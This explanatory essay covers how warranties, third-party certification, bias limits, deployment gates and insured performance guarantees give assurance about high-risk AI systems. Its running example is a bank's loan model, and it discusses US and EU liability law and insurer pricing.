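# Warranties, performance certification and deployment gates for high-risk AI

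## The problem of assurance and four ways to address it

Assurance means grounds that others can check for believing that an AI system will perform as claimed. It matters most for high-risk AI, meaning systems whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety, livelihood or rights, such as models that read medical scans, steer cars, screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Usually three parties have a stake. The developer builds or sells the system. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank, uses it on real cases. The third party is the person affected, such as a patient or applicant, who did not buy the system and may not know that it was used.

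Makers and buyers of steam boilers, aircraft and medicines faced the same difficulty long before those of software. Three of their methods are now used or under discussion for AI: warranties (promises with a remedy), performance certification (tested claims that an outside body vouches for) and deployment gates (no use until somebody grants permission). Discussions of AI add a fourth, limits on bias (caps on measured disparity between groups), because a system can work well on average but badly for some of the people it judges.

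### Why quality is hard to see

An AI system's developer knows more about it than anyone else, having seen the training data, the failed test runs and the discarded versions. In theory, if quality is verifiable and disclosure costs nothing, the best seller will publish its results, the second best will follow to avoid looking like the third, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* that in practice it often stops halfway, with sellers publishing flattering benchmarks, withholding bad ones, or making their products too complicated to compare.

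Errors also become apparent only over many cases. A bank can't tell a wrongly refused loan from a rightly refused one, because it never learns whether the person it turned away would have repaid. Trying the system out gives only limited help. A model that errs in 5% of cases has about a 36% chance of getting through twenty trial cases without a mistake, and a model that errs in 10% of cases still has about a 12% chance. Twenty clean decisions are therefore roughly three times as likely with the better model as with the worse one, which gives the bank some evidence for the better model, but not much on which to base a lending business.

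A system's performance also depends on where it runs. Erlei and colleagues give each system in their study one score for accuracy and another for data quality, which stands for how well the system generalises to cases unlike those it learned from. A buyer who sees only the accuracy score can easily pick a model that does well on the developer's test but poorly on the buyer's customers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further, arguing that variation in performance across contexts and constantly changing data limit what any check before use can predict.

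### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what this kind of ignorance does to a market. His example was used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one), and the argument runs in four steps:

1. Sellers know how good their cars are. Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars fetch the same price.
2. Buyers will pay only what a car of average quality is worth to them.
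3. Owners of the better cars find that price too low and keep them.
4. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, buyers offer less, and the next-best owners leave too.

The process can continue until no cars are sold. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values the same car at 1.5*x*. Every car ought to change hands, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But at a price *p*, only owners with cars of quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. This holds at any price, so no sale takes place.

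AI does not fit Akerlof's used-car model perfectly. The owner of a good car may hold it back from sale, but a developer has no reason to hold back a good system, since another copy costs it almost nothing. Akerlof's earlier remark about quality fits AI better. He notes that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for quality goes mostly to sellers as a group and hardly at all to the one who supplied it. A developer that spends a year on testing cannot charge more than a rival that spends a week if customers cannot tell their systems apart, so developers are likely to test less.

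Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment on how buyers respond to information about AI quality. Participants worked through three kinds of task, one of which was spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". With no information about quality, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned slowly. Showing accuracy scores alone improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Even with full disclosure, when lemons were common, participants avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were 90% accurate, and lost around 20% compared with full delegation. The scores they saw were also true, an advantage that real buyers lack.

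Akerlof lists institutions that develop where buyers cannot rely on sellers' claims about quality. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Licences and certificates attest to a level of skill, provided the body that issues them is credible. Brands probably do less for high-risk AI than for fast food, since errors can take years to surface. None of these protections extends to a loan applicant, who is not the developer's customer and cannot take her business elsewhere.

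### A loan model and four instruments

Suppose a developer sells a bank a model to decide 10,000 loan applications a quarter, and promises that it will get at most 5% of them, or 500, wrong. An error here is a decision that experienced loan officers, working from the full file and the bank's written lending policy, would reverse. (Defining errors by repayment would mean waiting years and would leave out everyone the model refused.) In its first quarter, the model wrongly decides 210 of 7,000 applications from group A and 240 of 3,000 from group B. The developer has kept its promise, since the 450 errors are 4.5% of all applications, but the error rate is 3% for group A and 8% for group B.

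| Instrument | Who acts | When | On what evidence | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance warranty | The developer promises; the bank claims | After each quarter | The error rate in files that loan officers re-examine | Above 5%, the developer pays, refunds or repairs |
| Performance certification | An outside certifier tests the model | Before sale, and at any renewal | The error rate on a set of test applications | The model gets no certificate; the bank may still buy it |
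| Bias limit | A law, regulator or contract sets the cap; the bank or an auditor measures | Before use, during use, or both | Error rates for groups A and B, taken separately | The bank corrects or withdraws the model, or pays a penalty |
| Deployment gate | A regulator, or the bank's own risk committee | Before the first live decision | Whatever evidence the gatekeeper has specified | The model stays off |

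A performance warranty is a seller's binding promise that a system will meet a stated level of performance, with a remedy if it does not. The trigger is the measured event that makes the payout due, here an error rate above 5%. If an insurer funds the payout, the warranty becomes an insured performance guarantee. Either way, the money goes to the bank, and an applicant whom the model wrongly refused gets none of it unless the bank chooses to share it.

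Performance certification is a statement by a body other than the developer that a system met a stated criterion in a stated test. A developer's own test report can contain the same figure but leave the buyer, like Akerlof's, unable to judge quality. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for any certificate. A certificate does not in itself entitle the buyer to a remedy. If the certified model errs in 7% of live cases, the certifier's statement about the test may still be true.

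A bias limit caps a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups. If the difference in error rates is capped at two percentage points, the loan model far exceeds the limit in a quarter when it comfortably meets its overall promise. Unlike the other instruments, a bias limit sets a standard without specifying who enforces it. A developer can warrant that the gap will stay under two points, a certifier can test for it, and a regulator can make it a condition of use.

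A deployment gate bars use of a system until stated evidence satisfies someone with the power to refuse. People often confuse it with certification, but a voluntary certificate informs the bank's choice without removing it. A certificate becomes a gate when it is compulsory. NTIA describes licensing this way, as certification that a developer must obtain before release.

### Control before harm, liability after it

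Deployment gates and certificates apply before harm occurs, while warranties and lawsuits provide compensation afterwards. Lawsuits do not require a promise from the seller. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls warranties "market-determined liability", in contrast to the liability that courts impose. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares control in advance with liability afterwards on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer would face a suit, and what each system costs to run.

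A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts two of these conditions, ability to pay and the likelihood of a suit, into a short formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm if one happens. Society does best when the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a firm with assets *y*, which expects a suit with probability *q*, will minimise

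*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*).

If *q* is below one, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm spends too little on care. A regulator can order more care, but it does not know each firm's risks, so it sets one standard for the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

For the loan model the four conditions pull in different directions.

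**Knowledge.** The developer knows how its system failed in testing and the bank knows its borrowers, while a regulator knows little about either. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, find that deployers and users have more information about how a system is used. This favors liability. But a regulator that watches many banks may notice a fault they all share. Shavell extends his model to such a case, where the regulator's standard corrects for a danger that the firms underestimate.

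**Ability to pay.** The bank can probably pay, but a small developer that has sold the same model to thirty banks may not be able to, because the same fault will produce claims from all thirty.

**Likelihood of a suit.** Liability is weakest on this point. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 250 people a quarter and each loses $2,000, for a total of $500,000. If one in fifty sues and wins, the defendants pay $10,000. In principle, a court can correct this by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that a harmed person sues and wins, so each successful plaintiff collects $100,000. Shavell gives this formula, but it requires the court to know *q*, and it exhausts a small firm's assets sooner. The one-in-fifty figure is invented, but there is little doubt that defendants would pay for less than the full harm. Curl and Rozenshtein single out harms that are too small individually to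 justify litigation but large in aggregate. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* interprets recent European reforms as an admission that people harmed by AI struggle to get the evidence they need.

**Administrative cost.** Courts are expensive per case. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. But those costs arise only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator checks compliance whether or not anything goes wrong. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) bases his case for negligence law on that difference. Administrative cost is a serious consideration for AI because there are so many systems, and NTIA thought it impractical to require certification of them all.

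These conditions favour some control before the loan model is used, chiefly because so few of the people it harms would sue, but they still leave a role for liability. In Shavell's model, combining regulation with liability usually works better than using either alone. The regulator can also set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of being sued leads riskier firms to exceed it. Liability stops adding anything only when suits are very unlikely or firms' assets are very small.

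Two later arguments adjust the balance. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is worth most where harm comes fast or cannot be undone. They class a biased loan system among the slow harms, which leave time to respond. Applicants still bear the harm in the meantime. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that because courts make mistakes, firms that cannot predict a verdict may stay out of a useful business altogether. A safety standard fixed in advance can therefore increase activity as well as restrain it.

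### Operating conditions and drift

Every figure in the loan example holds for particular operating conditions, meaning the users, data and setting that a performance claim covers. A promise of "at most 5% errors" is incomplete without them. A developer can warrant, and a certifier can test, a promise of "at most 5% errors on personal loans under $20,000, for salaried applicants in this region, with complete credit files". If the bank then runs the model on small-business loans, it is outside those conditions and can infer very little from the tested figure.

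Drift is a change in performance that occurs because real cases no longer resemble the test cases. It can happen even if the software is never updated and the bank uses it properly. Suppose group B grows from 3,000 to 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants, while the model still errs in 3% of cases from group A and 8% from group B. It now makes 120 errors in group A and 480 in group B, or 600 in total. The overall error rate has risen from 4.5% to 6%, although the software and its accuracy within each group have not changed.

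A test before release could not have captured that quarter's results, which is why NTIA wants the responsibility for proving a system's claims to continue throughout its life. The gap between the groups is still five points, so a limit on bias would not detect any change, but the warranty's 5% trigger has been reached. Whether the developer owes the bank anything depends on whether the contract's operating conditions covered the new mix of applicants.

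## Warranties: what sellers of AI promise and what the law adds

Whether the loan developer must pay the bank after a bad quarter depends first on what the developer promised. In the United States, the rules for such promises come mainly from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales of goods that nearly every state has adopted.

A seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them or showing a sample, if this becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". New York's version of the rule, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate, 2014), does not require the seller to use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty. The statement "at most 5% errors" in a contract for the loan model would be an express warranty.

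Fortnow and Kim explain in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* that the law also adds two implied warranties, which need no statement from the seller. Under the implied warranty of merchantability, goods from a regular dealer must be of average quality and fit for their ordinary purpose. A loan model that could not read a standard credit file would breach this warranty. The implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the seller knows, or should know, that the buyer has a special use in mind and relies on the seller's skill. If the bank told the developer that most of its applicants were seasonal farm workers and left the choice of model to the developer, the model would have to suit them.

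Sellers reduce these obligations in two ways. One is a disclaimer, which states that the seller gives no warranty or excludes a particular one. A disclaimer can remove implied warranties if it is conspicuous and uses recognised words such as "as is". The other is a limitation of remedy, which keeps the warranty in force but restricts what the buyer can recover, for instance to a refund.

Express warranties are harder to disclaim. Under the official notes to the UCC, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a general disclaimer cannot reduce the seller's duty to supply what it described. In one Hawaii case, a contract described a crane with treads 30 inches wide, and the seller breached an express warranty by delivering one with 24-inch treads. The court did not count the advertisements as a warranty because nothing showed that the buyer had seen them. Fortnow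 and Kim warn that a buyer may also be unable to rely on a spoken promise if the written contract has a clause making it the entire agreement.

### Is software a "good"?

Article 2 covers movable things. A driverless car plainly qualifies, but a diagnostic program that a doctor uses over the internet may be a service. When a deal mixes goods and services, most courts ask which was its predominant purpose, and the 2022 amendments to the UCC adopted a similar test. Article 2 also governs sales, while software companies usually license their products, though courts sometimes apply its rules to licenses by analogy.

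Fortnow and Kim think it should not matter whether a product is tangible, since people now buy software as they buy other goods. But they see contracts as the larger loophole, because the parties can agree to change most of the UCC's rules. A bank that uses a loan model online would therefore be unwise to count on implied warranties, and it needs the error rate in writing.

### Promises that resemble warranties

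Under the UCC, a seller's statements of opinion or of a product's value do not create a warranty. For example, a seller who calls a product "the smartest lending model on the market" has not promised anything a court could measure.

A service-level agreement usually covers availability or response time, with credits against the bill for outages. The loan model could be online 99.9% of the time and get half its decisions wrong without breaching such an agreement. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the buyer. It would help the bank if an applicant sued, but not if the bank lost money on bad loans. Product liability is a legal duty, which applies without any promise, to compensate people injured by a defective product, whether or not they bought it. In the United States, it generally does not cover purely financial losses.

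### What AI companies promise

Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ChatGPT for individuals outside Europe, OpenAI offers its services "as is" and does not warrant that they will be "uninterrupted, accurate or error free". It caps its liability at $100 or the past twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. It also forbids customers to use output about a person for decisions on credit, jobs or medical care. A bank that ran loan applications through such an account would therefore already be in breach of the contract if it complained about errors.

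Google's general terms, as Fortnow and Kim recorded them in 2023, disclaimed any warranty of "accuracy, reliability, availability, or ability to meet your needs". Amazon's terms, which covered its voice assistant Alexa, excluded liability for "damages of any kind" as far as the law allowed. Google's disclaimer also applied to its spreadsheet program, which, as Fortnow and Kim point out, hardly ever miscalculates. Companies disclaim warranties on good and bad products alike, so a buyer can learn little about quality from a disclaimer.

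Business customers get somewhat more. In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". This warranty covers only what the documentation describes, which may be nothing more relevant to the bank than a score on a public test. OpenAI does not promise accurate content, makes the customer responsible for checking it, and with some exceptions limits each side's liability to twelve months' fees. If the bank builds a loan system on OpenAI's model and a rejected applicant sues OpenAI over it, the agreement requires the bank to cover the cost.

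OpenAI is more generous on copyright. It promises to defend business customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, and to pay what they owe as a result, and the cap on liability does not apply. The promise excludes claims that arise from the customer's own content, and OpenAI's *Service Terms* also exclude test versions of products. Microsoft and Google have made similar commitments. Developers can probably accept copyright risk more easily because they chose the training data, whereas the loss from a wrong answer depends on how each customer uses it.

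Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, comes closer to promising performance. It has charged $0.99 for each query that its AI agent, Fin, resolves, and has offered new customers a money-back guarantee of up to $1 million. These terms suit a narrow job where the seller can count successes and a failure costs it little more than its fee. But the count can overstate Fin's success, because a query can count as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, and some of those customers have given up. Refunding fees would do little for a bank with a bad loan model, since one wrong decision can cost far more than the fee for making it. Some vendors therefore have an insurer fund larger payouts.

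### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis advertised its legal research tool, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to several such tools in 2024 and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model working without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

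The advertisement looks like an express warranty, since "100%" is hard to read as an opinion. But LexisNexis could reply that it had promised only that each link would lead to a real document. Every link could do so while the tool's answer still misstated what the document says, which the researchers counted as a failure. A law firm that sued would have to win the argument over what the advertisement promised, show that the advertisement was part of its bargain, and then address whether the tool counts as goods or services and any disclaimer in its subscription. The firm would be in a much better position if its contract promised that at most 5% of answers to an agreed set of questions would be wrong or unsupported, as judged by a named person.

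After Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, the researchers added its Westlaw tool. The error rates are now out of date, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since released newer systems. In tests that the evaluation company Vals AI published in October 2025, three other legal research tools and ChatGPT all outscored a group of lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part.

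### When the regulator checks the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims regardless of any disclaimers in the seller's contract. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. IntelliVision claimed that its face-recognition software was free of gender and racial bias, and the FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company lacked evidence for this claim. DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's.

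Orders of this kind mainly stop a company from repeating the claim without evidence. Buyers don't always get anything back, though a 2024 settlement gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts for Evolv's AI weapons scanners. The FTC's power also depends on the company having made a claim that can be checked, so a developer that publishes no error rate doesn't risk having to defend one.

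### Europe's new rules on defective software

From 9 December 2026, European law will make some liability for software impossible to disclaim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December. (The original text had "after 9 December", and the EU corrected it in May 2026.)

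Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no publicly known progress. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a private company and must rely on existing national law.

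The directive counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable without proof of fault. Four changes matter most for AI:

- No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.
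- The manufacturer remains responsible for faulty updates, and for missing safety updates, while the software is under its control.

Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, expect the new rules to lead to more claims. Most of the states they compare keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft does not include it.

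Still, the directive is not a performance warranty. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so missing an advertised score does not by itself make it defective. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of non-professional data. A patient injured after software misread her scan may have a case. The bank and its rejected applicants would not, because their losses are financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, which act on a customer's behalf. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for lost money, and JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by its agent.

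A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over AI. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to declare how accurate those systems are, but nobody receives compensation through that declaration.

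### Proposals to make warranties compulsory

Eran Kahana proposed in 2024 that the law should require developers to give warranties. In Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties*, he lists eight principles that the warranties and remedies should reflect, including accuracy, safety, reliability and objectivity. He is right that buyers seldom get such terms without asking. But no one can tell whether a warranty of "accuracy" has been broken until somebody chooses the error rate, the test and the operating conditions for each kind of system. Kahana leaves those choices to negotiation, where small customers have little power.

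Fortnow and Kim would instead remove the disclaimers. Until there are industry-specific rules, they want courts to stop enforcing the take-it-or-leave-it terms that come with AI products, except those that license the product and govern its use. Under their proposal, product liability would cover all AI systems, and the UCC would cover AI products and, where appropriate, services. Buyers would then rely on the implied warranties, but these require only average quality, and a court may have no settled average to apply to a new type of system.

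Massachusetts already has a narrower version of this rule. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316A* bars sellers of consumer goods and services from excluding the implied warranties, and a Commonwealth of Massachusetts reference cites *Jacobs v. Yamaha* (1995) as authority that consumer contracts cannot modify them. Businesses keep much more freedom to divide risks between themselves, so the rule would help a family with a defective home robot more than it would help the bank.

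The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal claim for breach of an express warranty. A claimant would have to prove that the developer made the warranty, that the system did not conform to it, and that this caused the harm. The bill defines a warranty as "any material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" about the system. Unlike the UCC, it does not require the statement to be part of a bargain, and the claimant need not be the buyer. A rejected loan applicant could in principle bring a claim over a developer's false promise to the bank, if she could show that it caused a harm the bill covers.

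The warranty claim alone would encourage developers to promise less. The bill therefore adds claims for careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous products, which apply even if the developer promised nothing. It also voids contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Several senators from both parties have since pressed for civil and criminal liability over the misuse of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports.

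A legal argument from 2026 bases the promise on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, instead of contract. American courts often ask whether a product departed from its maker's intended design. This test works for a brake pad that leaves the factory cracked, but it would make every crash of a driverless car a defect, however careful the designers were, because they intend the car never to crash. Under the proposed "tort warranty" of performance, a court would ask whether the car was more dangerous than consumers expect. No disclaimer could remove this warranty, and an injured person could sue without having a contract with the maker. An adequate warning would still count, because consumers who know of a risk do not expect the product to be free of it. Courts would have to examine warnings closely, or a developer could warn of so many errors that consumers would be entitled to expect almost nothing.

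### Can developers afford to promise?

A warranty on an AI product can cover one task under stated operating conditions and promise a particular error rate instead of perfection. A company that turns a general model into a loan system is in a position to offer one. OpenAI cannot know whether a customer will use its model to write a poem or to check a drug dose, and no developer could sensibly guarantee every answer. The case against a compulsory warranty is therefore much stronger for the underlying model than for the finished product.

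Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* (2025) raises other difficulties with the AI LEAD Act. A defect "at the time of sale" may be hard to identify in a system that keeps learning, and critics find the bill's standards too vague to guide developers. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. This seems particularly unfair for warranties, because a developer that relied on a valid disclaimer when it set its price cannot later charge for the risk.

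Prices would probably rise. Suppose the loan developer expects to miss its 5% target in one quarter out of ten, and must pay the bank $200,000 each time. The promise costs the developer an average of $20,000 a quarter, or $2 for each of the 10,000 applications. The bank bears that loss today, so much of the price increase would replace an existing cost. A large bank might still prefer to buy a cheaper model and cover losses from its own reserves. This is a reason to let businesses negotiate warranty terms while protecting consumers, as Massachusetts does.

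Critics also fear for innovation, especially at small firms that could not pay many claims at once. In a summary of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee replies that the bill would not stop companies from innovating and would only hold them accountable for their choices, but that does not help a start-up that cannot pay. The EU's directive has a more practical answer, which is to let a small company that supplies a software component agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it. The injured person can still claim from the manufacturer, which is more likely to have the money.

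## Insured performance guarantees: thresholds, payouts and prices

A developer may promise a bank in good faith that its system's error rate will be at most 5%, yet not have the money to pay if the system misses that target. Under an insured performance guarantee, an insurer backs the promise financially. Munich Re, a German company best known for insuring other insurers, launched the first such cover for AI, called aiSure, at the end of 2018. Few customers bought it at first, as Banham reports in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (2022), and the company did not form a dedicated team until 2021.

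### Whose losses the insurer pays

aiSure now comes in three forms. Vendor cover backs a promise to customers. If the loan developer misses its 5% target, it owes the bank money under its warranty, and the insurer pays that debt. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, with Munich Re paying for the losses from any it misses.

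Own-loss cover is for companies that use AI without a vendor's promise to rely on, perhaps because they built the model themselves. For example, a carmaker that leaves the final quality check to AI can insure against the error rate rising above an agreed level. Munich Re's *aiSelf* was a version of this cover for both self-built and purchased models.

A performance guarantee pays for a model's excess errors whether or not anyone sues. Liability cover pays when outsiders bring claims, such as job applicants who believe a hiring model discriminated against them. Under a typical errors-and-omissions policy, which insures professional mistakes, a customer would first have to sue the technology provider, Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners told GARP, an association of risk managers. HSB, an insurer in the Munich Re group, sells small companies liability cover for AI-related injury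 and property damage, which some ordinary liability policies now exclude.

### From a metric to a payment

The parties to a guarantee must first choose a metric. Overall accuracy, the obvious choice, treats all errors alike, though they seldom cost the same. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) modelled an AI system that reads mammograms. A false alarm costs roughly $1,200 in follow-up care, while a missed cancer occasionally leads to a malpractice payment of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They compared a system tuned for accuracy with one tuned to limit losses in the worst 5% of scenarios. In those scenarios, the system tuned for accuracy had losses 77% higher in routine screening and 297% higher in tests of women with symptoms or suspicious scans. A vendor could therefore meet an accuracy guarantee by choosing a setting that leads to larger losses in the worst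 scenarios.

The loan model has a similar problem. Approving a bad borrower can cost the bank the whole loan, while refusing a good one costs it only the profit on the loan. The parties could set a separate threshold for each kind of error.

Somebody must also decide what counts as an error. In the loan example, the bank's own officers do this, and the bank collects money for every extra error they find. An insurer would probably want an outside reviewer, or at least officers who decide each file without seeing the model's answer.

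Next, the parties set the threshold. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic, says in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that it depends on the model and on what the vendor has promised. In his examples, a valuation model must come within 10% of the final sale price, and a fraud detector must catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

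A guarantee's value depends largely on the gap between its threshold and the model's normal performance. If the loan model normally errs in 4% of cases, a threshold of 4% would trigger a payout in about half of all quarters, and the premium would mostly prepay for ordinary errors. With a threshold of 10%, the bank would collect nothing even if the error rate doubled to 8% for a quarter. In Prosiegel's *Insuring AI*, a talk to actuaries, Munich Re's lead underwriter for AI in North America described the insured risk as "errors above expectation".

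Insurers examine a model before offering terms. Munich Re first reviews how the developer built it, checking for weaknesses such as unrepresentative training data or poor monitoring. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short of the guaranteed performance. Prosiegel lists stress tests and variation in performance over time and between subsets of cases as evidence. Mosaic requires historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, which a new model will not have.

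The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* (2024) also warns that, with generative AI, there may be no objective standard for a bad answer, and the supplier of the underlying model may update it while the policy is running. Such an update could also affect the loan developer if it built its product on another company's model.

The insurer sets the premium from the chance of a breach and its likely cost. The parties then measure performance in the agreed way, and the insurer owes a payment if the result is beyond the threshold. For Mosaic's product, the customer does not have to allege negligence, according to Souter in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*. Bertram calls the product "parametric-like". A fully parametric policy pays a fixed sum, whatever the damage, when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as an earthquake reaching magnitude 7. Mosaic's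 policy still compensates for losses. A mortgage lender whose AI overvalued houses could prove the breach from the model's record, but it would presumably also have to show how much the inflated valuations had cost it.

### Pricing the loan guarantee

Suppose the guarantee pays the bank $200 for each error beyond 500 in a quarter, which is 5% of the quarter's 10,000 applications. The model's true error rate is 4% in nine quarters out of ten, and drift raises it to 8% in the other one.

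A bad quarter produces about 800 errors, 300 more than the threshold of 500, so the insurer pays about $60,000. If one quarter in ten is bad, the average payout is $6,000 a quarter, or 60 cents per application. This is the fair premium, the price at which the insurer would break even over many quarters if it had no other costs.

Ordinary bad luck adds almost nothing to this price. In a good quarter the model makes 400 errors on average. If errors occur independently of one another, the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies by chance, is

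√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 19.6.

In a good quarter, it would take more than 100 extra errors, or over five standard deviations, to breach the threshold. The probability of that is less than one in two million.

The premium therefore depends almost entirely on how often drift occurs and how bad it gets. An insurer that knew only the model's long-run average error rate of 4.4% would set the premium far too low, because the fair premium for a model with a steady 4.4% error rate would be a few dollars a quarter.

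Past records are the obvious basis for estimating drift, but they are usually short. If the developer has three years of results, with one bad quarter among the twelve, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true frequency of bad quarters runs from 0.2% to 38%. The fair premium could therefore be anywhere from about $130 to $23,000.

Chance matters more if the bank does not check every file. Suppose its officers re-examine 400 files at random and scale up the result. In about one good quarter in eight, the sample will still show an error rate above 5%. Each error in the sample above that threshold counts as 25 in the full set and costs the insurer $5,000. These false alarms would raise the fair premium from $6,000 to about $7,600. The parties would have to weigh that increase against the cost of re-examining the other 9,600 files.

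### Munich Re's research on estimating risk

Two papers with Munich Re co-authors describe ways to estimate how often a model will fail. Their main method is "distribution-free", meaning it does not assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular pattern.

*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) covers models that predict a number, such as a house price. The user sets a tolerance, and any prediction that misses by more than that is a failure. In its simplest form, the method counts the failures among past cases that the developer did not use for training. With 49 failures in 999 cases, the raw rate is 4.9%. The method then counts the next case as a failure too, which gives 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Singh and colleagues prove that such an estimate is, on average, no lower than the true failure rate. That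 suits an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk.

The proof holds only if new cases resemble the old ones or differ from them in a known way. When the mix of cases changes, the insurer can reweight the old records to match the new mix. In the earlier example of drift, group B grew from 30% to 60% of the bank's applicants. If the insurer counts each old record from group B twice and each one from group A as four-sevenths of a record, the original error rate of 4.5% becomes 6%, which is the bank's error rate after the change.

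In simulations, Singh and colleagues found that the reweighted estimates remained conservative under a strong shift, while the unweighted ones understated the risk. But they gave the method the exact weights, which an insurer would not have, because an insurer that sets a premium in January does not know who will apply for loans in June. Reweighting also fails if the correct decision for the same kind of application changes, for instance because the bank tightens its lending policy. Prosiegel calls this concept drift, and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which only the mix of cases changes.

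A loan model chooses between two categories, approve and refuse, and the theory is weaker for models of this type. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compared a related method with several alternatives on five image datasets. No method was consistently best. The researchers' own method did not understate the error rate in the tests, but they could not prove that it never would, and they left drift to future work.

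Methods like these could help an insurer establish that the loan model normally errs in about 4% of cases. But most of the premium depends on how often the error rate will reach 8% in a quarter, which these methods cannot establish. The insurer has to estimate that from stress tests and whatever records exist.

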